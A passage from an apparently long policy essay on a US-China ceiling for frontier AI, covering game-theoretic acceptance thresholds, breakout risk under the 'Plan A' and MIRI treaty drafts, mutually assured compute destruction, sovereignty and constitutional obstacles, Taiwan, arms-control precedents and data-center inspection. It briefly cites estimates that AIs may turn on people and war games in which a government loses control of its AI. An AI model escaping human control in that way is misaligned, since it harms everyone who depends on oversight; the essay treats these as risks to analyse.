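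In the fourth row, both countries expect to win: the leader puts its own chance at 80 percent and the follower puts its own at 60. The follower now accepts the ceiling only if it sees some risk of catastrophe. It would accept regardless of that risk if it put its chance of winning no higher than about 44 percent, or 31 percent if inspection lowers its payoff by 10. If both sides agreed that the race was even, each would accept the ceiling at any *p* above about 3 percent.

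The fifth row matters for Plan A because the calculation starts from a ceiling that carries no risk, while Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if Plan A goes ahead. Governments should compare that risk with the risk of continuing the present race. Kokotajlo thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on people if the race continues, so Plan A is still safer by his estimates. But a president who put *p* at 20 percent would, in the starting case, accept a ceiling with no risk and reject one with Plan A's risk.

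MIRI answers the relative-power objection by pointing to the size of the catastrophe. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should make leaders act, since governments already impose strict safety rules, such as those for the nuclear industry, against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. In the starting case, a 10 percent risk isn't enough, because racing is still worth 65.6 to the leading power and the ceiling only 55. The ceiling becomes the better choice if a catastrophe is worth −206 or less, which is about twice as bad as winning is good. Most people would surely rate extinction as worse than that, so MIRI's argument succeeds with anyone who accepts that the risk is 10 percent.

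Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The majority gave a lower chance, and the two governments need not believe either group. If Washington puts *p* at 2 percent and Beijing puts it at 20, Washington won't be persuaded by Beijing's higher estimate. Disagreement about *p* and disagreement about who is ahead are the most serious gaps in the example. A crisis might raise both governments' estimates of *p* at once.

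The example also treats each country as a single person. Kokotajlo argues that winning would be worth much less than 100 to most Americans, because superintelligence could let a president or the head of a company become a dictator. Winning would be worth less even to a president if frightened rivals started a war to prevent it. These are good reasons for voters and generals to want a ceiling, but weaker ones for the few people who expect to control the technology. Kokotajlo admits that those people are the hardest to persuade.

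Finally, *p* may depend on how the countries race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of when countries would choose a moratorium, notes that a follower may cut corners to catch up, while a leader may be able to pause from a position of strength. So the follower that accepts so readily in the example could be the more reckless of the two if there were no deal. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that, while the follower races, some limits on the leader lower its own risk of causing a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world.

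### Why a ceiling gets easier to break

The 55 in the example depends on the ceiling lasting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how chips could help enforce agreements, argues that a country that defects restarts the race with a better chance of winning but loses the protection from catastrophe that the deal gave both sides. The most stable deal is therefore the one that gives the first defector the smallest advantage.

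In the example, with a 10 percent risk that the renewed race would end in catastrophe, a country would gain by defecting if it put its chance of winning above 65 percent. If the risk were 20 percent, that threshold would rise to 92 percent. Fear of catastrophe keeps countries in the deal, and anything that makes breakout faster weakens the deal.

Forethought argues that Plan A would make breakout much faster. The plan pauses software progress around 2030 but lets countries keep building data centers, so total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that began in 2033 would run about 25 times faster than one that began in 2030. One that began in 2040 would run about 600 times faster, so a process that would have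 taken a year in 2030 could take less than a day.

Forethought calls this accumulated compute "dry tinder". Banned methods would accumulate too, because companies would publish even the algorithms that the consortium judged too dangerous to use. A defector could start using them all almost immediately. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to try. Each government would then have to worry that someone else would start first, and might start its own project to avoid falling behind.

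The explosion would probably take longer than a day. Some research steps take a fixed amount of time however many chips a company has, because somebody must run an experiment and wait for the result before designing the next one. But the argument holds even if the explosion takes a month, because a rival would still have very little time to notice, decide and respond.

The main danger comes from the chips in declared data centers. Astral Codex Ten reports that the planners estimate a hidden project with the untraced 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A government that took over its own monitored sites would start with far more chips.

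The MIRI draft has a milder version of the problem because it restricts research, so fewer banned methods would accumulate. But it leaves existing chips in place, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could then break out of the treaty quickly. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The drafters let the chips remain so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to address the added risk of breakout.

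A change of government could end a deal even if neither side cheated. Kokotajlo's team has run about ten war games that began with the two countries willing to make a Plan A deal. Kokotajlo recalls that in roughly two of them, a new administration lifted the limits after a few years, raced ahead and lost control of its AI. The ratio means little because such games reflect their players' assumptions, but the sequence is easy to imagine in a country that holds an election every four years.

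### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A proposes letting each country destroy the data centers that the other has built since the deal. It calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. If the deal collapsed, both sides would return to roughly the compute they had before it and would race no faster than they would have in 2029.

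Kokotajlo would use two mechanisms. First, new American chips would need a regular coded message from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Second, each country would build its new data centers in a foreign country within its rival's reach. In the scenario, the American ones are in Mongolia and the Chinese ones are in Canada. If the rival moved to seize a site, the staff would presumably wreck the chips first. Kokotajlo thinks such a move would be much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles landing in Northern Virginia.

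*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that each government would be putting its economy at the mercy of its greatest rival. That danger would be definite from the day of signing, while the danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain. A country could also use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by destroying both countries' compute. Beijing might itself fear an unstable American president.

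Kokotajlo replies that destruction is meant to be ruinous for whoever starts it, so nobody would start it over a tariff. They would do so only to stop something even more frightening, such as a rival's intelligence explosion.

But if a government would lose that much by destroying data centers, it may not do so even when it should. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it strikes first. Forethought points out that the same fear would discourage a country from destroying a cheater's data centers, since it would lose its own. China would have another reason to hold back, because by 2040 it would have a little over half as much compute as the United States, and destruction would return it to a tenth. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, or the cheater could rebuild quickly.

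Kokotajlo accepts that a government might call its rivals' bluff in this way. He thinks the rivals would hold back only if they judged the danger modest, and that even then the world would have had several years of slower and more open progress. This is a fair defense of Plan A as a policy for the world, but it is less reassuring to a government deciding whether to join, because that government would be relying on a safeguard that might fail when a threat was serious but uncertain.

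The need to act quickly makes this worse. Radar can show nuclear powers whether missiles are in the air, but, as the LessWrong critic notes, experts would probably disagree about whether an intelligence explosion was under way. Forethought thinks a delay of days could be fatal. As one remedy, it suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without waiting for human approval. That would contradict the pledge on human involvement in military operations that Bessent described in November.

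Friedman fears that exposed data centers would invite attack. Nuclear submarines can survive a first strike, so their owners can wait, but a government that expected to lose its data centers might strike during a false alarm. The coded messages reduce this danger somewhat, because a country that struck first would still need its rival's codes to keep its own chips running. The codes would not help if that country had secretly disabled the switches, which Forethought lists as something a defector might do.

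Third countries would have to agree as well. Friedman complains that the planners treat Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could take their place and that many would welcome the money and influence. He may be right that countries would volunteer, but a host would also gain the power to seize or destroy the sites, and he expects difficult negotiations over who gets that power. Forethought adds that once Europe caught up, the United States might have to trust China to destroy some European data centers on its behalf.

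The planners also left out a procedure for settling disputes before anyone used the switch. In their scenario, a Chinese company works on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators do not. The president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The LessWrong critic thinks this omits the main purpose of an international agreement, which is to settle disputes by some rule other than raw bargaining power. The critic argues that governments would hesitate to sign if any dispute could end with the loss of much of their economy.

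Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He argued that even without one, open research and the threat of destruction would be better than the present race. The team's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* stresses that the deal creates no central planner for the world, which should make it easier for both governments to accept. But without a central planner, nobody could break a tie between them. The critic doubts that Washington and Beijing would accept the same tie-breaking rule.

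Forethought would reverse the plan by banning new data centers and chip factories while letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. If such a deal collapsed, the countries would need time to build more compute before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative, though he prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Freezing construction today would also roughly preserve the United States' present ten-to-one lead in compute. That would make the ceiling easier for Washington to accept, but it would give Beijing much better grounds for calling it containment.

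## Does sovereignty rule out moving chips and admitting foreign inspectors?

Sovereignty alone does not rule out foreign inspection, because the United States and China have both accepted some. International inspectors visit civil nuclear sites in China, and from 1988 Soviet inspectors were stationed for years at the gate of a missile plant in Utah. The treaty blueprints would require more. Under the MIRI draft, a Chinese official could stop an American company from training a model, and a country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give up or disable most of its AI chips.

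"Sovereignty" covers three objections to such terms. Some people object to foreign officials on national soil. Others would accept inspectors, but not an outside body with the power to halt domestic activity. And a government might agree to both, then find that its constitution or courts prevented it from keeping the promise. Most arms-control treaties raise mainly the first objection, because their inspectors observe and report, and governments decide what to do next.

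### Who could stop work at a data center?

Scher and colleagues would give the treaty's technical body power over domestic activity. It could pause a training run that showed worrying capabilities. In an emergency, its director could immediately tighten the compute limits for up to thirty days.

The United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, which partly answers Kratsios's complaint about centralized global control. But the veto would not protect either country from the other. If the Chinese inspector withheld consent to a run above 10^22 FLOP, the American company could not start, and Washington would have no decision to veto. Both governments must also agree to any lasting change in the rules, so China could keep a limit in force after the United States wanted to relax it. An American senator who dislikes international agencies may dislike this arrangement even more,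 because a rival government could block what American companies do.

The draft's terms for challenge inspections are much less intrusive. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block one on its own territory. The inspected country would also approve the individual inspectors and face at most 20 such visits a year. These terms address much of the objection to foreign officials arriving at short notice. They also make the inspections less useful, since a government hiding a data center would vote against a visit to it. Its refusal would look suspicious, but the other side would still have no proof. Undeclared sites could therefore go uninspected even while inspectors lived at the declared ones.

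The exit terms are probably the most intrusive in the draft. A member that withdrew would have to send its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to recipients the council approved, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties. When the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, it gave six months' notice and surrendered nothing. The stricter rule has a good reason behind it, because a country could otherwise join, build up its chips and leave. But a government that joined would have to tell its voters that it was giving up most of its freedom to change its mind.

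### What American law would require

Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block one. The Senate approved the 1987 missile treaty by 93 to 5. In 1999 it rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests by 51 to 48, three years after President Bill Clinton had signed it. A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses of Congress for ordinary majorities, as Richard Nixon did for a 1972 agreement that froze numbers of missile launchers. A president can also make an agreement alone, but it would not give officials new powers to enter private buildings or move private property.

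Those powers would have to come from legislation, which can be slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law to carry it out until October 1998. The MIRI draft expects countries to find and move their chips within 120 days, so Congress would have to act before the treaty took effect. Friedman adds that the fifty states influence energy supply and construction, so a federal law might not be enough to get new sites built on time.

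The draft also depends on a technical body that can change the limits quickly, which would be hard to do under American law. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress could tell an agency to adopt each new AI limit, but the agency would need time, and companies could challenge the limits in court.

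Searches are a more manageable problem. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. The Department of Justice's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, explains how the government planned to reconcile the amendment with international inspection of private chemical plants. Officials expected most owners to consent. If the owner of a declared plant refused, they would seek an administrative warrant, which requires showing only that the inspection follows reasonable, neutral standards. For an undeclared site, they might need a criminal warrant, which requires evidence that someone has probably broken the law.

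Congress then chose a stricter rule. The U.S. Code requires a criminal warrant for any challenge inspection that the owner opposes, even at a declared plant. It also prohibits obstructing an authorized inspection, though the president may refuse one on national security grounds.

Administrative warrants could probably cover periodic visits to declared data centers. Continuous monitoring is harder, because the warrants that the Department of Justice described have start and end dates, and most declared chemical plants would face no more than two routine inspections a year. A license might work better. Congress could make accepting monitors a condition of operating a large cluster. Scher and colleagues cite a domestic precedent in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, although those inspectors are American officials.

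The Department of Justice also relied on chemical companies' history of heavy regulation, which meant they could expect less privacy. Data centers have no comparable history. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests steps that would help create one. National regulators would first collect usage reports and audit large data centers, and an international agency would later monitor the national systems. Foreign inspectors would then check regulators' work more than they searched companies themselves. Belfield thinks building such institutions could take years or decades.

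Challenge inspections of undeclared sites would cause more trouble. The MIRI draft requires access within 24 hours. If the tip came from Chinese intelligence, American officials would have to persuade a judge to issue a warrant based on whatever evidence Beijing was willing to share. Meanwhile, foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site, which raises a separate Fourth Amendment problem. The chemical treaty lets a government take its constitution into account, so the United States would not break it if a judge refused a warrant. The MIRI draft's article on challenge inspections contains no such exception. Negotiators could easily add one, but Beijing would notice that it gave Washington a lawful excuse that China could rarely claim under its own legal system.

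Some American critics thought that even the chemical inspections went too far. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* notes that an international secretariat chooses the American targets and carries out the searches. The Cato Institute's *Constitutional Problems Enforcing Biological Weapons Convention* raises a similar worry about inspections proposed under that treaty, citing the appointments clause, which governs how people are given federal power. The Senate approved the chemical treaty anyway, and no court has struck down its inspections. But chemical inspectors only look and report. A Chinese official whose approval an American company needed to train a model would be exercising power over Americans at home, which would make the appointments clause objection much stronger.

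The draft's research ban would face a free-speech challenge too. An algorithm in a published paper is arguably speech, and American courts are very reluctant to let officials block publication in advance. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether private researchers' ideas can be classified as soon as they exist.

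### How much would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. MIRI responds to the fear of mass confiscation by saying that owners would keep their chips. Under an appendix to the draft, clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay in place, while those below 1,000 would move to shared sites. The draft does not say which rule applies between those sizes. Chips would be removed from any site that could not be secured, whatever its size.

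Compensating companies on these terms might cost little. American courts seldom order compensation when a rule merely makes a business less profitable. In 2021 the Supreme Court did find that California had taken property from farmers by making them admit union organizers, but it indicated that access required as a condition of a license would generally not be a taking. Moving a company's chips to another building is closer to a seizure, but the amounts are small. At MIRI's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cluster of 100 is worth about $3 million.

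Leaving the treaty would cost far more. At the same price, 100,000 H100s in one data center would be worth about $3 billion. The exit terms could oblige the government to export or destroy the contents of every such site. The owners would have a strong claim for compensation, so a future president might find the treaty too expensive to leave.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, raise the opposite legal objection. They worry that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while members of the Chinese Communist Party made sure that nobody in China obeyed it. This is a good reason to reject a treaty that relied on each country to police itself, but a weaker reason to reject the MIRI draft, which puts American inspectors in Chinese data centers because Chinese law would not be enough.

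### What party control changes in China

Chinese leaders would face few legal obstacles at home. A committee of the national legislature ratifies treaties, and Chinese courts cannot strike down a law. But a foreign government cannot rely on Chinese law to restrain the people who make it.

A Narrow Path, the ControlAI blueprint, calls for national regulators independent enough from politicians to stop training runs and even dissolve companies. China's regulators do not have that independence. They tend to enforce AI rules in campaigns that follow the Party's priorities, so a regulator who found a favored company breaking the treaty might face pressure to ignore the violation.

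Beijing also has trouble controlling the provinces. During a 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Provinces now also have AI companies and data centers to protect, such as the speech-recognition company iFlytek in Anhui and the cloud computing sites in Guizhou. A sincere government in Beijing could therefore submit a false register without knowing it. Foreign inspectors might even help it, though it would surely prefer to send its own people first.

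China's civil nuclear industry shows that foreign inspection can work without independent regulators. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work there alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. They need those agencies to be technically competent and to provide records they can check. AI negotiators could ask for the same things and drop the demand for independence, which Beijing would probably refuse.

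The nuclear example has a serious limit, because China is one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and opens its sites voluntarily. China lists the eligible facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The MIRI draft would cover every cluster above a fixed size, including those Beijing would never have listed.

For more than a decade, Beijing cited sovereignty and state secrets when it refused to let an American regulator inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. Two years later Beijing agreed to inspections in Hong Kong, and the regulator said it had obtained complete access. The auditors' files were much less sensitive than a frontier data center, but the case shows that Beijing can drop its sovereignty objections when refusal would do serious economic harm.

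Friedman thinks the planners credit each country with the other's strengths. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure, but bad at independent auditing and truthful disclosure. The United States has stronger legal institutions but much less ability to reorganize private industry quickly. This seems right, and it suggests that the United States would be more likely to miss the deadline for moving chips, while China would be more likely to meet it with a register that nobody outside China trusted.

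### Is 120 days credible?

The main text of the MIRI draft sets the 120-day limit for every covered cluster, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest ones. A state that followed the appendix could be in breach of the main text for about twenty months.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Registered by, in the appendix | Time to reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Less than 1.2 days |
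| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | Less than 12 days |
| More than 100 | Day 100 | Less than 117 days |
| More than 16 | Year 2 | Less than 2 years |

The timetable in the appendix makes more sense. The smallest clusters in each size range must register by about the time they would finish an illegal training run begun on the first day. Registering the largest sites first is also practical for governments, because those sites are the easiest to find and hold most of the chips. So 120 days may be enough to account for most of the world's AI chips, but probably not for most of the clusters.

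Any register of chips goes out of date quickly as the stock grows. If the stock doubled every year, for example, it would grow by about a quarter in 120 days and by almost a fifth between the 90-day updates. New chips are still the easier part of the problem, since few factories make them and inspectors could follow each one from the production line. Scher and colleagues argue against tracking only new chips and waiting for the old ones to become insignificant, because the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden rather than on their share of the world total.

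Smuggled chips are a harder case. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If the Chinese authorities missed 1 percent of the higher figure, those 10,000 chips together could break the ceiling in little more than a day. Owners of smuggled chips would have good reason not to report them. The draft suggests buying the chips or offering their owners cheap electricity at a monitored site. This would probably work better on a small company than on a government that wanted a secret reserve.

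Finding room for the chips should be easier. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a cluster of 1,000 needs 0.7 megawatts plus cooling, about a hundredth of what a site with 100,000 uses. But someone has to locate each cluster, settle who owns it, move it and install the monitoring. Governments could do much of this work before the treaty took effect and the 120 days began, and the drafters want them to track clusters above 1,000 chips in advance. Without that preparation, states would probably miss the deadline, and some might not admit it.

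### Taiwan

The company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China as an equal, since Beijing would not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way around this. Taiwan is not a party, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

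That arrangement is a good precedent for inspection but not for the rest of the draft. Beijing does not control the IAEA, but it would have a veto on the AI treaty's Executive Council, which could limit world chip production and would have to approve sales of chipmaking machines between members. The technical body would also pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to China and the United States. If Taiwan accepted these terms, its most important industry would depend on the consent of Beijing, which wants to absorb Taiwan and would receive detailed reports on its factories.

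Friedman is therefore right to treat Taiwan as a bargainer with its own demands. Taiwan might want a security guarantee, or inspectors from other countries and a rule keeping company data from Beijing. China could object to any special terms that made Taiwan look independent. A milder version of the same problem would arise with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies supply essential machines and memory chips.

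### What Moscow refused and what it accepted

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to put nuclear energy under an international authority. The authority would own or manage the dangerous activities, from uranium mining onward, and would have the right to inspect any country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

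The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order: to ban and destroy existing weapons before countries agreed on controls. It objected to losing its veto and to giving inspectors access to its whole economy, and it expected the Americans and their friends to dominate the authority. It was also building a bomb, which it tested in 1949. Sovereignty was a real concern, but it is hard to separate from relative power, because Moscow would have opened its territory while the United States kept its monopoly on the bomb. China could make a similar complaint about an AI treaty that exposed its chips before the United States had given anything up.

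*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that policymakers should reconsider an international monopoly of this kind for AI. A single project would need less invasive monitoring than limits on many national projects would, though it might erode sovereignty. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that a government may prefer more invasive monitoring if it can keep its own program.

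By the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union had narrowed their dispute over inspections to how many to allow each year. They were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and the instruments of the time could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for about 20 inspections a year, the same number as the MIRI draft's limit on challenge inspections, and later came down to seven. Nikita Khrushchev offered three at most and regarded the visits as an opportunity for spying.

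The two sides were further apart than a gap of four inspections suggests, because they had not agreed how large an area each visit would cover or who would conduct it. The Senate would probably also have rejected a complete ban. In August 1963 the two countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could monitor the other from outside. The treaty did not ban underground tests, and they went on to conduct more than a thousand.

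An AI agreement could partly fail in the same way. Governments might limit only the largest data centers, which satellites and power records can reveal, and leave smaller clusters alone. That would avoid most of the sovereignty problem, but it might also push development into places the treaty did not cover, as the test ban did.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went much further. It eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and officials from each side visited the other's bases to confirm it. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and checked the vehicles that came out. Soviet inspectors did the same outside the Hercules plant in Utah.

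Moscow had several reasons to agree. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, and Gorbachev badly wanted them gone. He also needed calmer relations with the West to cut military spending and reform the economy, and he had come to think that secrecy made other countries exaggerate the Soviet threat. The Soviet Union had already accepted foreign inspection of military exercises on its territory in 1986, so admitting inspectors was a smaller step than it would have been in 1963. The inspections were also reciprocal.

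The United States then developed sovereignty objections of its own. Its negotiators had proposed inspections almost anywhere at short notice. Once Gorbachev showed that he might agree, American officials had to consider Soviet inspectors visiting US intelligence sites and weapons contractors, and in August 1987 they retreated to a narrower plan. The United States has not consistently been willing to accept the access it demands of others, and an AI treaty would test that willingness again.

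*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case in which great powers agreed to hold back a potent military technology that they could not readily replace. The Soviet record fits that finding, since Moscow refused to give up the atomic bomb when nothing could replace it. The agreements of 1963 and 1987 left both powers with alternatives. They could still test underground after the first, and after the second they still had long-range missiles that could hit many of the same targets. A country that stopped training frontier AI might have no equally good alternative, so the acceptance of inspectors in 1987 is a weaker guide to AI than it first appears.

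### What the inspection record can tell AI negotiators

Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution in 47.4 percent of cases, compared with 4.9 percent for two-country treaties.

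Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of parties that inspected each other. The IAEA, for instance, relies on cameras and seals that work between visits. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of computing as the main method, with visits as a backup. This could reduce objections over sovereignty, since a sensor on a power line is less provocative than a foreign official stationed on site.

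The ratio does not show that choosing an institution reduces the visits a treaty needs, because institutions often monitor things that suit sensors, such as stored nuclear material or the tremors from an explosion. The comparison also covers only treaties that governments had agreed to, so it cannot show how often a demand for inspection prevented a treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues chose not to address whether the United States and China would sign.

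The MIRI draft mixes the two traditions. It has an international technical body, but it also gives American and Chinese inspectors their own powers and bars members from interfering with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance. All ten non-interference promises in the database come from two-country treaties. The count seems to omit a similar clause in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, perhaps because that treaty never took effect.

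Like missile factories and nuclear plants, large AI data centers are easy to find and depend on equipment that few companies make. Belfield calculates that the dual-use goods on the nuclear export-control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A treaty can count chips, even though it can't count and cap talent or software. Dodge and Hochberg dismiss the comparison with arms control because AI depends on both, and on electricity, which they say nobody can count and cap either.

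The comparison is weakest for the work inside the building. Inspectors at Votkinsk could watch the exits because a missile was too large to leave the plant unnoticed, but someone can send a finished AI model out over a cable. The same chips can also train a medical system or a cyberweapon, so inspectors must judge what a computation is for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that some earlier inspection procedures did not require such judgments. The inspected sites also differ. Hercules was a private company, but it made missiles for the government and had little choice about the visitors, whereas a commercial data center may hold the records of thousands of customers who never agreed to admit a foreign official.

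An AI inspectorate would also struggle to hire staff and keep its rules current. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change enough to require new rules every 6 to 24 months. Each revision would give governments another chance to object to what inspectors may see, so Washington and Beijing would have to agree to foreign inspection repeatedly.

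## Can inspectors check a data center without learning its secrets?

Inspectors could probably confirm how much computing a data center does while learning little about its owner's business. They would learn more if they had to judge what the computing was for, and most if they had to judge whether a company was using forbidden methods. The blueprints require different checks, so the objection that inspection gives away secrets is much stronger against some terms than others.

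### What could leak

The most valuable thing in a frontier data center is usually a model's weights, the parameters set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. An engineer who understands a new training method can remember it without copying anything. Inspectors might also see training data, some of it licensed or private, and whatever customers have typed into the company's products.

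Companies worry that a competitor will get for free what they spent billions on. Governments share that worry because the competitor may be in a rival country, and they also worry about the building's physical security. An inspector who learns where the power and cooling lines run also learns how to disable the site. The MIRI draft allows members to attack data centers as a last resort, so its inspectors would be collecting information useful for such an attack.

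Inspections have been used for spying before. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose the security apparatus that protected his regime. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Friedman argues that even with Plan A's monitoring equipment, each side would still have to trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence.

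Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection gives away nothing new if a rival's spies already have everything it might accidentally reveal. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, which meant that none could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign state. The argument is reasonable for the outside of a building, which satellites can photograph, but less convincing for algorithms, because an inspector may have a right to see a file that a spy would have to find.

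The United States would lose more than China if inspections exposed secrets. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, while the top American companies guard theirs. A leak of methods would also mostly help the country that is behind, so Washington's objection about trade secrets is partly about relative power.

### What the blueprints would make companies show

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could read a developer's code and training data but not take them away. The technical body's staff would read the data under supervision, at the site or through a secure system, and a log would record what they opened. But the developer would have to give that body copies of the model on request, including the finished version.

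The draft is unclear about what happens to those copies. One article says members will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Another requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives. An American company would want to know which article applied to its model before handing over a copy.

The ceiling makes this disclosure less risky. Companies could not train new frontier models, and the medium-sized training runs that needed approval could use only methods on a shared whitelist, so the code should contain few new ideas worth stealing. The larger risk is to the frontier models that companies already own, which would still be running in buildings with resident inspectors.

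Checking the draft's research ban would be more intrusive. American and Chinese officials could interview each other's AI researchers, with an official from the researcher's own government present, and place auditors inside organizations they considered high-risk. Researchers would find it hard to show that they aren't working on a forbidden algorithm without describing their actual work.

Plan A removes this problem by ending secrecy around AI research. *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay in support of the plan, quotes its central promise: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." Customers' conversations would stay private. Rivals have shared sensitive technical data before. Under the START I nuclear treaty, which took effect in 1994, the United States and Russia gave each other almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, along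 with any equipment needed to read it. But their missile forces were similar in strength, and neither was giving up a lead.

*ai 2040 transparency plan* also describes less open versions. In one, auditors inside the research data centers could pass out so little information that everyone else would have to trust them. Another would ban compute-intensive AI research and rely on declarations and physical inspections, without giving anyone access to algorithms, so the strictest limit on AI would expose companies the least. The MIRI draft's inspectors need to read training code only because the draft permits medium-sized training runs, and negotiators who cared most about secrecy could ban those too.

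### Checks that do not touch the data

Managed access lets the host of an inspection hide things that have nothing to do with compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed rules for this. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of opening them all. Inspectors can limit chemical tests to checking samples for substances on the treaty's lists, so they need not learn what else the plant makes. If the host refuses access to something, it must try to answer the inspectors' question another way.

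The same rules would suit a data center fairly well. Staff could turn off screens and cover whiteboards, and inspectors could pick five halls out of fifty to visit. They would see the building and its hardware but not the software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

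Inspectors could also stay outside and measure what crosses the perimeter. The American inspectors at Votkinsk could weigh departing vehicles and x-ray some of them, but they could not enter the plant. At a data center they would measure electricity, heat and the volume of network traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using power meters to estimate the total computing at a site and checking that the declared work accounts for it. Inspectors would learn how busy the chips were without seeing the models or data, but a competitor who obtained the readings might be able to tell when a company's business was growing. Power readings alone would also be weak evidence of what the chips were doing.

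Inspecting randomly chosen racks, the cabinets that hold connected chips, would fill part of that gap. Inspectors would compare the serial numbers inside with the register and check that nobody had added the fast cables that training needs. They would learn what hardware the company used and how it connected the chips, which can be a trade secret, but they would not need to see any data. Belfield describes a remote check that reveals only whether a chip is in use. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to a random chip, and a late answer may mean that the chip is busy with undeclared work.

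### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors need evidence from inside the computation to find out what the chips computed. Harack and colleagues propose collecting it through cryptographic commitments, which are short codes calculated from files. A code does not reveal the file, but it will no longer match if the file is changed. A company can therefore give inspectors the codes now, keep the files and prove later that it has not altered them.

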